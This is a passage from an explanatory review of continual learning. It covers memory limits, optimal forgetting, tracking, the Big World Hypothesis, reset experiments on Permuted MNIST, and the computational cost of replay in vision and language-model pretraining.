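Without rounding, the forgetting term would be zero at any learning rate. Anyone who knows the new state and the latest reading could run the update backwards and recover the old state, because a number with infinitely many digits can store unlimited information. Rounding creates a trade-off between forgetting and implasticity. Kumar and colleagues set the capacity to 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) and plot both errors against α. As α rises, forgetting increases and implasticity falls, though both trends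 reverse slightly near α = 1. The best learning rate is lower when the quantity drifts more slowly. At their noise level, it is about 0.59 for η = 0.9 and about 0.25 for η = 0.99.

The best learning rate doesn't depend on the capacity, however. It is the same for an agent with 1 bit as for an agent with unlimited memory. The reason is that the state consists of an exact weighted average of past readings plus accumulated rounding noise. A fixed capacity fixes the ratio between the two, whatever the learning rate. The agent should therefore choose the learning rate that makes the exact average as informative as possible, and this choice has nothing to do with the noise. A smaller memory makes the average blurrier but does not change how far back it should reach. (If one fixes the amount of rounding noise per step instead of the capacity, the best learning rate does rise with the noise.)

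Limited capacity guarantees some error, but it doesn't follow that the agent should discount the past more steeply. In this example, the right discount rate depends on how fast the world drifts and how noisy the readings are. An agent with unlimited memory would discount old readings at the same rate, because they are out of date. The example also leaves out some demands on capacity. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that adjusts its own learning rate, and they acknowledge that the extra numbers it needs to do this would take up some of its capacity.

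### Dividing a small memory among many signals

With only one quantity to track, the agent has no decision to make about what to store. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, extend the problem to many quantities. In their version, several hidden signals evolve by known linear equations with Gaussian noise, and the agent receives noisy readings and pays the squared error of its estimates. Engineers call this a linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, and without a memory limit they solve it with the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining each new reading with the previous estimate. Wen and colleagues add the requirement that the agent state may hold at most B bits of information about the history. (The limit applies to the average amount of information, so it is somewhat softer than a fixed number of memory cells.)

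The solution has two steps. The first ignores the need to update the state incrementally and finds the best estimate that carries only B bits about the history. This is the Kalman filter's estimate, shrunk towards zero, with noise added. The second step gives conditions under which an agent can produce this estimate step by step, from its old state and the new reading. The conditions always hold for a single signal, provided the agent has some memory, and for any number of signals that do not affect one another. Whether an agent could sometimes perform as well when the conditions fail is an open question.

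For one signal, the lowest possible long-run error is

M + (Σ − M) / 4^B,

or M + exp(−2B)(Σ − M) with B in nats. M is the error that remains even with unlimited memory, and Σ is the error of an agent with no memory at all. Each extra bit cuts the avoidable part of the error to a quarter. Take a signal that keeps 95% of its value at each step, with both noise variances equal to 1. Σ is then about 10.3 and M about 0.6. One bit of memory brings the error down to 3.0, two bits to 1.2 and three bits to 0.8.

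With several independent signals, the agent should give each small piece of memory to the signal with the largest remaining avoidable error. Suppose one signal has an avoidable error of 16 and another has an avoidable error of 1. The first bit goes to the first signal and cuts its error to 4, and the second bit cuts it to 1. The agent should store something about the second signal only if it has more than two bits. One of Wen and colleagues' test cases has 300 signals, of which 100 keep 99% of their value from step to step, 100 keep 95% and 100 keep 90%. Under their formula, all the memory goes to the slowest signals, the 99% group, until each of them has about 1.2 bits. The fastest signals, the 90% group, get nothing until the total reaches about 223 bits.

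This is a stronger conclusion than the one from the single drifting signal. The agent constantly sees readings of the fast signals and could learn from them, but it does best to ignore them completely, because what it learned would soon be out of date and would take up capacity better used for the slow signals. In Kumar and colleagues' terms, the optimal agent accepts implasticity about some things in order to remember others. But Wen and colleagues' agent knows from the start how each signal behaves. A real learner would have to find out which of its knowledge will last, and the formula doesn't show how to do that.

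### What never forgetting would require

The opposite approach is to ask what a learner would need in order never to forget. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* starts from a strict definition, under which the learner must pass some fixed test on every task so far, after each new task, for any possible sequence of tasks. After the first task, some weight settings pass the test. Each later task can rule out some of these, and the learner must always pick one that remains.

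The two-weight model from the first section shows why this takes perfect memory. Task A leaves every setting with w₁ = 1. Task B then leaves only (1, −1), but a different second task might have left only (1, 7). A learner that had lost track of some of the surviving settings would fail if a later task left only those. Perfect memory in Knoblauch and colleagues' sense means that the learner can still reconstruct the surviving settings, or at least one from each group of settings that pass and fail exactly the same tasks. It doesn't have to store the data, and in this model the equation w₁ = 1 is enough. The proof also assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough to single out any of these groups. If later tasks can be of only a few kinds, a learner may need to remember much less.

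The NP-hardness result uses a different argument. A learner that always finds a surviving setting could also be used to work out whether any exists, and for some kinds of sets this question is NP-hard. Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate the result with a linear model that must predict every example to within a fixed error, but this illustration seems to be mistaken. Each example puts two linear inequalities on the weights, and linear programming can efficiently find weights that satisfy them all. The difficulty for the learner is therefore storing the inequalities, since it can solve them efficiently if it has kept them.

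The hardness claim is more secure for neural networks, but it isn't specific to continual learning. Fitting even a three-unit network exactly to one fixed dataset is NP-hard in the worst case, yet engineers still train far larger ones. The memory result therefore matters more. Knoblauch and colleagues also use it to explain why replay tends to beat regularisation. In their account, stored examples let the learner approximate the set of surviving settings, whereas a penalty assumes the set has a particular shape. This fits the results on Split MNIST without task labels, although a buffer of a few hundred images is far from perfect memory.

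Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, calculate how much memory a learner would need. Their learner sees k tasks, one after another, and some single rule labels all of them correctly. Four quantities matter:

- k is the number of tasks.
- d is the VC dimension of the class of possible rules, meaning the largest number of data points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way.
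- b is the number of bits it takes to write down one data point.
- ε is the error rate that the learner may have on each task.

The learner may draw any number of examples from a task while the task lasts, and any one rule can be written down in about d × b bits. Even so, Chen and colleagues prove that for some classes of rules, any learner that sees each task once needs memory proportional to k × d × b / ε. Ten times as many tasks require ten times as much memory, so the learner saves little memory compared with training a separate model for each task.

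The simplest version of the proof shows why the learner needs so much memory. It uses k blocks of points. In each of the first k tasks, the learner sees a few marked points from one block, all labelled 1, so it could get all of these tasks right by answering 1 to everything. The last task concerns just one of the blocks and shows that many of its other points are labelled 0. The learner must now tell the marked points in that block from the rest. It couldn't have known which block would matter, so it needs to have remembered the marked points from all of them. (It could instead memorise the long list of points labelled 0, but that takes just as much memory.) This is a problem for any learner that discards information it doesn't seem to need, because that information can become essential later.

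A learner can need much less memory if it sees the tasks several times. With c passes through the whole sequence, Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs memory of about (k/ε)^(2/c) × d × b, ignoring smaller factors. For 1,000 tasks and an error rate of 1%, k/ε is 100,000, so the multiplier is about 316 with four passes and 10 with ten. This agrees with Evron and colleagues' finding that forgetting fades when tasks repeat. The algorithm uses boosting, in which each pass trains a new classifier that concentrates on the examples the earlier ones got wrong, and the final answer is a majority vote. If the final answer must instead be a single rule from the original class, Chen and colleagues prove that the learner may still need memory of roughly k × d × b / (c³ε).

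These are worst-case results. Chen and colleagues built their class of rules to be as hard as possible, and they prove only that such classes exist. Real tasks often share structure, so that learning one reduces the memory needed to store the next, and the proof does not rule this out. It also does not cover a learner that aims to do well on most tasks instead of all of them. Even if the memory needed grows linearly, a network with billions of weights may have room for every task it will ever meet. In the hard cases, a fixed memory is only certain to run out if the stream of tasks is long enough.

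### A learner that never forgets

Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, describe a procedure that avoids forgetting by design. It works with whole sets of weight settings instead of a single one. In the two-weight model, it goes as follows:

1. After task A, the learner stores every setting that minimises the loss on A, which is the line w₁ = 1.
2. For task B, it considers only the settings on that line, and keeps the ones that minimise the loss on B. Only (1, −1) is left.
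3. For each later task, it again searches only within the set it has kept.

Peng and colleagues prove that this learner solves every task as well as the model can, provided that at least one setting minimises the loss on all the tasks at once. The result is then the same as training on all the data together. They point out that this condition also avoids the NP-hardness result, since the learner no longer has to find out whether a shared solution exists. The procedure is still hard to run because finding every setting that minimises a neural network's loss is far beyond current methods, which is why Peng and colleagues call their learner "ideal".

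By the same reasoning that led Knoblauch and colleagues to perfect memory, the learner can't store less. In linear regression, though, it needs little storage, because it keeps only one solution and a list of the directions in which it can move without harming any old task. The list never gets longer, because a new task can only remove directions. In the two-weight model, the list is empty after task B, so the learner can take on a third task only if (1, −1) already solves it, which the condition in effect guarantees. In another of their examples, where the learner looks for a small set of directions that accounts for all the data, storage grows whenever a task contains something new.

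Peng and colleagues also use this framework to study replay. Under a similar condition, a learner that trains on the new task and s stored examples from each old one comes close to the ideal result. The error term for each old task shrinks roughly as √(n log n / s), where n is the number of weights. The guarantee therefore means little unless s is much larger than n log n, which is well over ten million examples per task for a network with a million weights. If tasks share a fixed-size buffer equally, each has fewer stored examples as tasks accumulate, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubles the error term for each. But this is only an upper limit on the error, and replay with small buffers often works much better than the limit suggests.

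The ideal learner can solve every task only if the tasks share a solution. When they don't, it still searches only among the settings that suit the earlier tasks. Peng and colleagues describe two regression tasks whose solution sets are parallel and never meet. The learner settles on the solutions to the first task and makes no progress towards the second. The same happens with the one-weight model from the first section. After task A, the learner can choose only w = 1, so it gets task B wrong for as long as task B lasts, even if task A never comes back.

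## When does forgetting improve performance?

Peng and colleagues' ideal learner preserves its performance on task A by performing worse on task B. That may be worthwhile if A comes back often, but if A never returns, the learner does worse on B for no benefit. Kumar and colleagues propose an objective that takes into account how often tasks return.

### Scoring a learner on what comes next

Their objective comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to earn rewards. After each action the agent receives a reward R, a number that measures how well it did. In classification the reward can be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. For an agent that predicts electricity prices, it can be minus the squared error. The agent's score is its average reward over an unlimited future:

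r̄ = lim inf E[(R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T)) / T] as T → ∞.

E stands for the expected value. The limit inferior, lim inf, is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, and it covers the case where the average never settles. The designer tries to make r̄ as large as possible within a limit on computation per step. Kumar and colleagues do not specify the exact limit, because the bottleneck may be arithmetic on one machine and memory or communication between processors on another. In classification, r̄ can be the average online accuracy, which is the share of examples that the agent labels correctly as they arrive.

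An agent with unlimited resources could retrain on its whole history after every example. When resources are limited, it has to choose what to use its memory for, and the objective partly determines which choice is best.

Old knowledge is worth keeping only if it improves later decisions. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a credit card fraud detector. Once a new security measure makes a type of fraud impossible, the system can forget how to detect it without lowering its average reward, although the forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues would still count this as forgetting. Quick relearning can also replace memory. A software engineer who has forgotten a programming language can relearn it at the start of a year-long project and still do the project well.

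An agent can also gain by learning how its world changes, because this helps it decide what to remember. Suppose an agent picks one of two coins at every step and earns 1 for heads. Coin 1 lands heads 80% of the time. Coin 2 is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and at every step someone may swap it for a new coin chosen the same way. If the chance of a swap is 1 in 1,000, a coin 2 that has just landed heads will keep landing heads for about 1,000 steps. The agent should remember that result, and after tails it should try coin 2 again from time to time. If the chance of a swap is 999 in 1,000, the last toss of coin 2 barely helps predict the next, and the agent should always pick coin 1. An agent that doesn't know the chance of a swap therefore benefits from learning it.

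Kumar and colleagues also simulated a choice between two options whose payoffs drift gradually. An agent that gave less weight to short-lived information earned more than a standard agent that ignored how long information would last, and its lead was larger when information went out of date faster. But both agents knew the drift rate in advance, whereas a real agent would have to learn it.

The objective averages over an unlimited future, so no finite stretch of time affects it. An agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps can score the same as one that doesn't. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but reply that slow learning does lower the score in a world that keeps changing, because the agent has to learn again and again. Their experiments, like any others, measure the average over a finite run.

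### Relearning in a world that never changes

An agent can also do better on the objective by forgetting things that are still true and will certainly matter again, as with the small network that relearns each season's electricity prices.

Even if a network could hold both patterns less accurately, it should forget and relearn them when seasons are long enough. As a made-up example, suppose a season lasts 182 days. Relearning its pattern makes each prediction 1 unit worse for a week, which adds 7 units of error. Holding both patterns makes every prediction 0.1 units worse, which adds about 18 units over the season, so the network should forget and relearn. If seasons lasted only 30 days, holding both patterns would add 3 units and relearning would still add 7, so the network should keep both.

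Researchers call this kind of behaviour tracking: the agent keeps following the best solution for its present situation instead of converging to one solution for all situations. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, argued that tracking can beat any converging algorithm even when the problem never changes. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, demonstrates this with a very small world. It has twenty positions, ten in a black region and ten in a white one, and an agent wanders between them at random. On some steps the agent looks at the colour, after first predicting the chance that it will see black. Its only adjustable memory is a single number w, from which it computes the prediction y = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Each time it looks, it updates w by

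w ← w + α(s − y),

where s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α is the step size.

If α shrinks over time, w settles at 0 and the prediction at 0.5, which is the best fixed answer because half of the world is black. If α stays large, new observations quickly overwrite old ones. With α = 4 and w = 0 at the start, seeing black once raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.88, and seeing it again raises the prediction to 0.92. Seeing white once then lowers it to 0.23. Overwriting old observations works here because the agent moves only one position at a time, so the next colour is usually the same as the last.

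Koop measured the loss as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the colour it then saw. Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The best tracking agents had a loss of 0.10 when they looked on 80% of steps, 0.24 when they looked on half, and 0.45 when they looked on 20%. Tracking helped less when the agent looked rarely, because it might have crossed the border between looks. Very large step sizes did worse than always answering 0.5, because they made the agent overconfident.

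Koop also let the memory fade without new evidence by multiplying w at every step by a forgetting factor (a number below 1). This further reduced the loss for the agent that rarely looked, but did not help the one that looked on 80% of steps. Koop points out that part of the benefit was luck, because fading pulls w towards 0, which is the best long-run answer in this world.

A memory of one number is an extreme case, but tracking also won in a larger test, Go on a 5×5 board. The fixed version of a Go program trained on 250,000 games against itself and then played without changing its weights. The tracking version started each game with random weights and, before every move, played 10,000 practice games against itself from the current position. The tracking version usually had less training in total, yet it won 62.5% of games when both versions used the simplest description of the board and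 86.5% when both used the most detailed one. It also needed less than half the computing time per game, but only because Koop retrained the fixed version from scratch for every game. If the fixed version had trained once and kept its weights, it would have used less computing time in total by the third game.

The Go result is weaker evidence about limited memory than it appears. A more detailed description of the board lets a fixed solution represent more, so it should shrink the advantage of tracking, but the advantage grew. Koop found this slightly surprising and suggested that features of the small board might explain it. The tracking version could also relearn easily because it knew the rules and could generate its own practice games. The hospital and the Mars rover in Farquhar and Gal's examples could not relearn this way.

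Even in Go, combining long-term knowledge with fresh learning worked better than forgetting everything. Koop reports results from David Silver, who tested three versions of the program against GnuGo, an open-source opponent, at its weakest setting. With only long-term weights, learned in advance, the program won 5% of its games. With only short-term weights, learned afresh during play, it won 18%. With both, it won 32%. Kumar and colleagues also criticize a common industry practice that forgets too much. Their example is an agent that trains a new price-prediction network from scratch every month on the last twelve months of data. The agent discards the computation from earlier months and can never learn a skill that takes more than a year of data.

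### The Big World Hypothesis

The Big World Hypothesis is a reason to doubt that a larger network would remove the need for tracking, even if limited memory is what makes tracking worthwhile. Amii (2023), an Alberta research institute that hosted a talk on the subject by Khurram Javed, describes it as the view that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which therefore can't represent the best policy. Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, set out the hypothesis in a 2024 paper. It is a claim about which problems matter in practice, and it can be false for a narrow task whose best policy a large network can represent.

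In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) try to make the idea precise. They say that in a simulated world, the agent's finite capacity should limit its performance, and any agent that stops learning should do worse than it could by continuing. They criticise existing synthetic tests for changing the data in unnatural ways and for poorly representing a small agent in a big world.

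In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object to imposing an information capacity on the agent from outside, as Kumar and colleagues' theory does. Such a limit is hard to measure or enforce outside simple examples, and it restricts scaling, which has driven much of the progress in machine learning. They instead treat the agent as part of its environment, like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules and together can carry out any computation. The environment is then always bigger than the agent, however large the agent becomes.

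Lewandowski and colleagues give this agent a goal they call interactivity, which is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and in the second term the program can also use the past. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but can be predicted from its past. Since nobody can compute K in general, the paper uses prediction errors instead and measures how much lower they are for a predictor that keeps learning than for a frozen copy. The paper proves that an agent whose goal is high interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning.

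The theorem meets both conditions for a big world, but we can conclude little from it about agents with ordinary goals. A predictor that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy, so its score is zero by definition. An agent that predicts electricity prices may or may not need to keep learning, depending on the prices and the size of the agent.

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) defines an environment as open-ended if an agent can keep improving only by acquiring information at a rate that does not fall to zero. To keep improving in such an environment, an agent with a fixed capacity would eventually have to discard information as fast as it acquired it. This does not make catastrophic forgetting inevitable, since the agent could discard what it needs least. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's page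 for a podcast with him and Javed, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

### An experiment in which most tasks never return

Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences of their objective on a modified Permuted MNIST. They scrambled the labels as well as the pixels in every task, so all the 3s might become 5s. This leaves a network with little to carry over from one task to the next. They also used the first permutation in every other task and each of the others only once, in the order P1, P2, P1, P3, P1, P4 and so on.

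There were 100 permutations with 400 labelled images each. At every step the agent received 16 images drawn at random from the current 400. A task lasted either 2,000 steps, so that the agent saw each image about 80 times, or 20,000 steps, for about 800 times. Even the shorter tasks gave the agent time to reach 100% accuracy. The score therefore mostly measures how quickly an agent memorises a small set of images, rather than how well it handles new ones.

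All the agents used a network with two hidden layers, at first of 1,000 units each, and a replay buffer. At each step they made one gradient update on the 16 new images and 16 old ones from the buffer, which held a random sample of everything since the start or the last reset. They differed as follows:

- Large Memory had a buffer with room for 1,000,000 images.
- Small Memory had a buffer with room for 1,000.
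- Reset had the large buffer, but emptied it and gave the network new random weights after each task.

Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate on a separate sequence of 100 permutations, then averaged the results over only three random seeds.

They first compared the two buffer sizes on tasks of 2,000 steps. Small Memory quickly forgot permutation 2, which never returned, while Large Memory remembered it. Yet the two agents had similar average online accuracy. Large Memory would have scored much higher on a test of old tasks, even though its extra memory brought almost no benefit during the run.

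The small buffer suited this stream because permutation 1 makes up half of the stream and so fills about half of the buffer, or 500 places. By the end, each of the other permutations has about five. Small Memory therefore kept rehearsing the one task that returned and forgot the others, though it had no rule for telling them apart. If the important task returned only rarely, the same buffer would hold few examples of it.

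The result also follows closely from the design, since Kumar and colleagues built an environment in which old tasks are nearly useless to a neural network. An agent with unlimited computation could still use them. It could store the images from the first task and would then only need to work out how each new task had rearranged the pixels and labels. For images of 784 pixels, that takes about 6,400 bits for the pixels and 22 for the labels. The agent could then match each new image to a stored one and look up the answer. Whether old knowledge is useful can thus depend on how much computation the agent has available to use it.

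Kumar and colleagues next tested whether relearning could replace memory by comparing Reset with the agent that kept its weights and its large buffer. With tasks of 2,000 steps, Reset did noticeably worse, because it had to learn permutation 1 from scratch every time. With tasks of 20,000 steps, it did only slightly worse, because the errors it made while relearning were averaged over ten times as many steps. If relearning added the equivalent of 100 wrong steps, for instance, it would lower accuracy by 5 percentage points in a 2,000-step task but by only half a point in a 20,000-step task.

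Finally, Kumar and colleagues kept the tasks at 20,000 steps and reduced the width of the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 100, 25 and 10. As the networks shrank, Reset began to outperform the agent that never reset. At a width of 10, the accuracy of the agent that never reset also declined over time. They conclude that forgetting may help when computation is tight, because limiting computation per step also limits the size of the network.

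### Did freeing memory help the small networks?

A real shortage of capacity is plausible here. With images of 784 pixels, the widest network has about 1.8 million parameters and the narrowest about 8,000, while the 100 permutations contain 40,000 labelled images. But resetting changes several things at once, and each of them could have produced the gain:

- The network no longer has to fit the old tasks, which frees capacity for the new one.
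- New random weights replace weights that may have lost plasticity through long training.
- With the buffer empty, all 32 images in each update come from the current task. The agent that never resets spends half of each update on the buffer, which is mostly old tasks once the run is well under way.

Kumar and colleagues say that the narrowest network lost plasticity when it was never reset. Its accuracy would fall whether it was running out of room for more tasks or becoming worse at learning, so the fall doesn't identify the cause. The trend across widths doesn't identify it either, because a network with ten units per layer has few to spare if some stop learning. A full reset helped the small networks, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that forgetting old tasks was the reason.

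Testing two more agents would separate the explanations better. One would keep its weights but empty its buffer after each task, so it would stop rehearsing old tasks. The other would keep its buffer but take new random weights after each task, so it would still have to learn the old tasks. If only the second agent matched Reset, the gain would come from restoring plasticity, and a method that restored plasticity while keeping useful knowledge would probably be better than either agent.

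Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, come closer to such a comparison. They build on Kumar and colleagues' objective and study two extremes with the same training computation per step. A joint learner trains on a mixture of all tasks so far, as if it had an unlimited replay buffer. An independent learner resets its weights at each new task and trains only on the current data. They also consider a variant that trains only on current data but starts each task from its old weights, which separates the effect of carrying over weights from that of rehearsing old tasks.

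Their analysis divides the difference between joint and independent learning into two parts. The independent learner pays a temporary cost while it learns each task from scratch. The joint learner may pay a lasting cost, because fitting old tasks can pull it away from the best solution to the current one. A simplified version shows how these costs lead to what they call a critical task duration. If learning from scratch costs D in total and retention costs I at every step, a task of N steps favours resetting when

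N × I > D, or N > D / I.

With D = 50 and I = 0.01, the critical duration is 5,000 steps. If retention causes no lasting loss in performance, there is no critical duration.

This account fits Kumar and colleagues' results reasonably well. A wide network can fit old and new tasks together, so I is close to zero and resetting gains nothing, even in long tasks. A narrow network has to compromise between tasks, so I is larger and resetting can improve performance. But the theory assumes that training converges, and that a learner that keeps its old weights eventually performs as well on a task as one that starts afresh. A network that has permanently lost plasticity violates the second assumption, so we can't use the theory to tell which explanation is right for the narrow networks. The comparison also favours the joint learner by ignoring the memory needed to store old data.

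Lanzillota and colleagues report that experiments in image classification and reinforcement learning support their predictions. An intermediate learner, which trained on a window of recent tasks, did better than both extremes when the tasks drifted in a controlled way. In their view, training on everything is a bet that future tasks will resemble past ones. They limit their claims to settings where only performance matters, and they don't conclude that retention is usually a mistake.

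### When is a skill worth keeping?

The average-reward objective suggests a simple rule for a single skill. Let p be the chance that the agent will need the skill again during some period, let R be the reward it would lose while relearning it, and let V be the extra reward that the same memory would earn during that period if the agent used it for something else. The agent should keep the skill if

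p × R > V.

Suppose a skill has a 1% chance of returning, relearning it would lose the agent 50 units, and the memory it occupies is worth 1. The expected loss from forgetting it is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so the agent should forget it. If relearning would lose 10,000 units, the expected loss rises to 100, and the agent should keep the skill. The break-even chance of recurrence is V / R, which is 2% in the first case and 0.01% in the second. In the electricity example with long seasons, each season is certain to return (p = 1), but the network should still forget because relearning loses 7 units and the memory is worth 18.

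The rule is only a rough guide, because its three quantities depend on the learner as well as the world. If a network has spare capacity, V is close to zero and forgetting gains almost nothing. R is smaller if traces of the old skill survive in the weights and speed up relearning, as French found in some early networks. R is larger if the network has lost plasticity, and the agent may be unable to relearn if the old data are gone and the environment supplies no more. Skills in a neural network also share weights, so dropping one may free little memory or damage another skill that depended on it.

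The chance that a skill will be needed again is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, especially for rare but critical skills. Suppose relearning a skill would lose an agent 10,000 units of reward, and freeing the memory it occupies would gain 1 unit per period. The agent should then keep a skill it will need once in 5,000 periods and forget one it will need once in 20,000. To tell the two apart from experience alone, it would have to observe tens of thousands of periods.

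## What does it cost to remember by replay?

A learner that uses replay keeps an old skill by storing examples and doing extra training on them, so the resources this takes are easy to count.

### How replay works

A learner with unlimited storage can keep every example it sees. One with a fixed buffer needs a rule for what to keep, and in supervised continual learning the usual rule is reservoir sampling. With room for m examples, it works like this:

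1. The learner stores the first m examples.
2. When a later example arrives, the nth overall, the learner stores it with probability m/n and otherwise discards it.
3. Each newly stored example overwrites a random old one.

After n examples, every example so far has the same chance, m/n, of being in the buffer. To see why, suppose this was true one step earlier, so that an old example was in the buffer with probability m/(n − 1). The new example overwrites it with probability (m/n) × (1/m) = 1/n, so the old example survives with probability (n − 1)/n. Multiplying m/(n − 1) by (n − 1)/n gives m/n. The learner therefore keeps a fair sample of everything it has seen, without knowing how long the stream will last or where one task ends and the next begins.

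The learner then computes each weight update from a batch of examples, with a fraction α drawn from the buffer and the rest new. If every batch came from the stored data alone, a simpler method, each new example would become less likely to be drawn as the store grew, as Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. To get through the same amount of new data, a learner with replay needs 1/(1 − α) times as much computation as one without, which is 1.33 times as much when 25% of each batch is old data and twice as much when 50% is.

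Generative replay, as in VGR, fills the part of each batch reserved for old tasks with a generator's imitations instead of stored examples. Farquhar and Gal used generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained to produce examples that a second network mistakes for real ones. They trained generators at the end of each task and drew samples from all of them at the start of the next.

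### What 100 tasks would cost

Suppose a learner is trained on 100 tasks of equal size, one after another, and a task-pass is one round of training on one task's data. Training only on new data takes 100 task-passes. Retraining on everything after each task takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050. Replay with equal parts old and new data doubles the computation per step, so it takes 200 task-passes, about a twenty-fifth of the computation for full retraining.

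The computation per step stays the same, but each old task gets a smaller share of the replay as tasks accumulate. A buffer of 1,000 examples holds an average of about 10 per task after 100 tasks, and with reservoir sampling about one task will have three or fewer by chance. During the last task, each old task gets about 0.5% of the training, always on the same few examples. The learner could instead rehearse every old task as much as it trains on the new one, but the total would then return to 5,050 task-passes. If computation were fixed, the hundredth task would get only 1% of the training.

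Farquhar and Gal timed generative replay on single-headed Split MNIST, using one Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics processor. Full generative replay took about 52 minutes, 18 for the main network and 34 for the generators, and reached 96% accuracy. A shorter version used a third of the generated images, 20 passes through the data instead of 120, and a fifth of the generator training. It took about 10 minutes, 2 for the main network and 8 for the generators, so it saved 42 minutes and lost six points of accuracy. VCL with stored examples took about 7 minutes but was less accurate than even the shorter version.

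The full version saved storage but no computation. It generated about 6,000 images per digit, roughly as many as the real dataset holds, so during the fifth task the main network trained on about 48,000 imitations and 12,000 real images. Retraining on all the real images would have used the same amount of data and required no generators. All of MNIST's training images fit in less than 50 megabytes, so the generators would be worth training only if something prevented the learner from keeping the originals. Farquhar and Gal also say that generative replay scales badly with the complexity of the data and with very long series of tasks.

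### Were more elaborate methods worth the computation?

By 2023 researchers had refined replay in many ways. In *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?*, Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023) compared several of these methods on ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks received the photographs in ten batches of 100 classes. The researchers counted an update each time a network adjusted its weights for one image, and scored a prediction as correct if the right label was among the network's top five.

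| Method | Accuracy | Memory and storage | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run on all the data | 89.1% | 192.9 GB | 115 million |
| iCaRL | 44.0% | 22.3 GB | 80 million |
| BiC | 73.2% | 22.3 GB | 120 million |
| WA | 81.1% | 22.3 GB | 133 million |
| DER without pruning | 82.9% | 22.7 GB | 213 million |
| REMIND | 79.4% | 2.1 GB | 59 million |

Three of these methods needed more updates than training once on all the data. DER, the most accurate, also had ten times as many parameters by the end, because it adds a new feature extractor for every batch. Most of the methods officially store 20,000 images, or 3 GB, but they also hold the whole current batch while they train on it, so they actually use at least seven times that much storage. REMIND used far fewer resources because it freezes the early layers after the first batch and replays the network's compressed internal features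 instead of images.

Harun and colleagues conclude that a method that needs more computation than training from scratch is hard to justify. This is fair if nobody needs a working model until all the data have arrived. But if an engineer retrained from scratch after every batch, the nine later rounds would take about 620 million updates with the same number of passes through the data, and even DER needs only about a third as many.

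Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, compared methods under a fixed budget. Their learners could store every past example but could make only a fixed number of updates per time step. The data came in 20 steps, from two sources:

- ImageNet2K gave the learner 1.2 million images from ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes at the start, then 60,000 images per step from 1,000 new classes. In one version the new images were shuffled, and in the other they came class by class.
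- Continual Google Landmarks V2 had 580,000 photographs of landmarks, in the order in which people uploaded them.

The learner could make 400 updates per step on ImageNet2K and 100 on the landmarks, each with a batch of 1,500 images. By the last step on ImageNet2K, this was enough to revisit only a quarter of the stored images. Methods that did more work per update were allowed fewer updates. Distillation, which here trains the network to match the outputs of an earlier version of itself, could make 267 on ImageNet2K. Methods that scored images before choosing which to replay could make 200.

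No method consistently beat simple random sampling from the stored data. The main improvement came from drawing equally from every class, which gave 2.5 points more accuracy than uniform sampling on the shuffled ImageNet2K stream. Prabhu and colleagues therefore used class-balanced sampling as the baseline for their other comparisons. One of the best distillation methods scored 54.9% against the baseline's 55.9% on the shuffled stream, 64.0% against 64.9% on the class-by-class stream, and 26.4% against 35.7% on the landmarks. Its final deficit on the landmarks shrank from 11.4 points with 40 updates per step to 3.9 with 400, which suggests that lack of computation was the main problem. Choosing images by clustering or by their loss did worse than picking them at random, because choosing took half the learner's computing budget.

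These results favour the simplest form of replay, but only for a learner that can store everything. They also show that a tight computation budget limits performance. On the shuffled ImageNet2K stream, a network retrained at every step, each time with all the computation allowed up to that point, did better than any of the continual methods. Over 20 steps, this retraining takes 10.5 times as much computation.

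### How much old text do language models need?

Developers often update a language model by continued pretraining, or training it further on a large body of new text, such as legal documents or a more recent crawl of the web. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes replay as widely used and often effective here. In recent experiments, the share of old text ranges from 10% to 65%. *DACP* (2025), which adapts models to summarise phone conversations, mixes 25 billion tokens of general text with 25 billion from the new domain.

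The best evidence on savings comes from *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model with 3 billion parameters on web text from 114 months between May 2013 and July 2024, one month at a time. After a long first round of training, the model saw the same number of tokens each month, half of them new and half drawn evenly from all earlier months. The learning rate also fell over the years. The model trained on 440 billion tokens in total and, on general web text, roughly matched a series of seven models retrained from scratch about every two years. That series took 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many.

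To see what replay costs in learning, Li and colleagues compared each model's loss with that of a model trained on all the months together. These are the averages for three versions without the falling learning rate:

| Training data each month | Extra loss on older months | Extra loss on the current month |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half new, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 |

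Replaying old text as half of the training mix prevents most of the forgetting, and the model learns new text only slightly less well. Drawing equally from every month reduces forgetting slightly further, but the model learns new text much less well because the newest month makes up less than 1% of the mix by the end.

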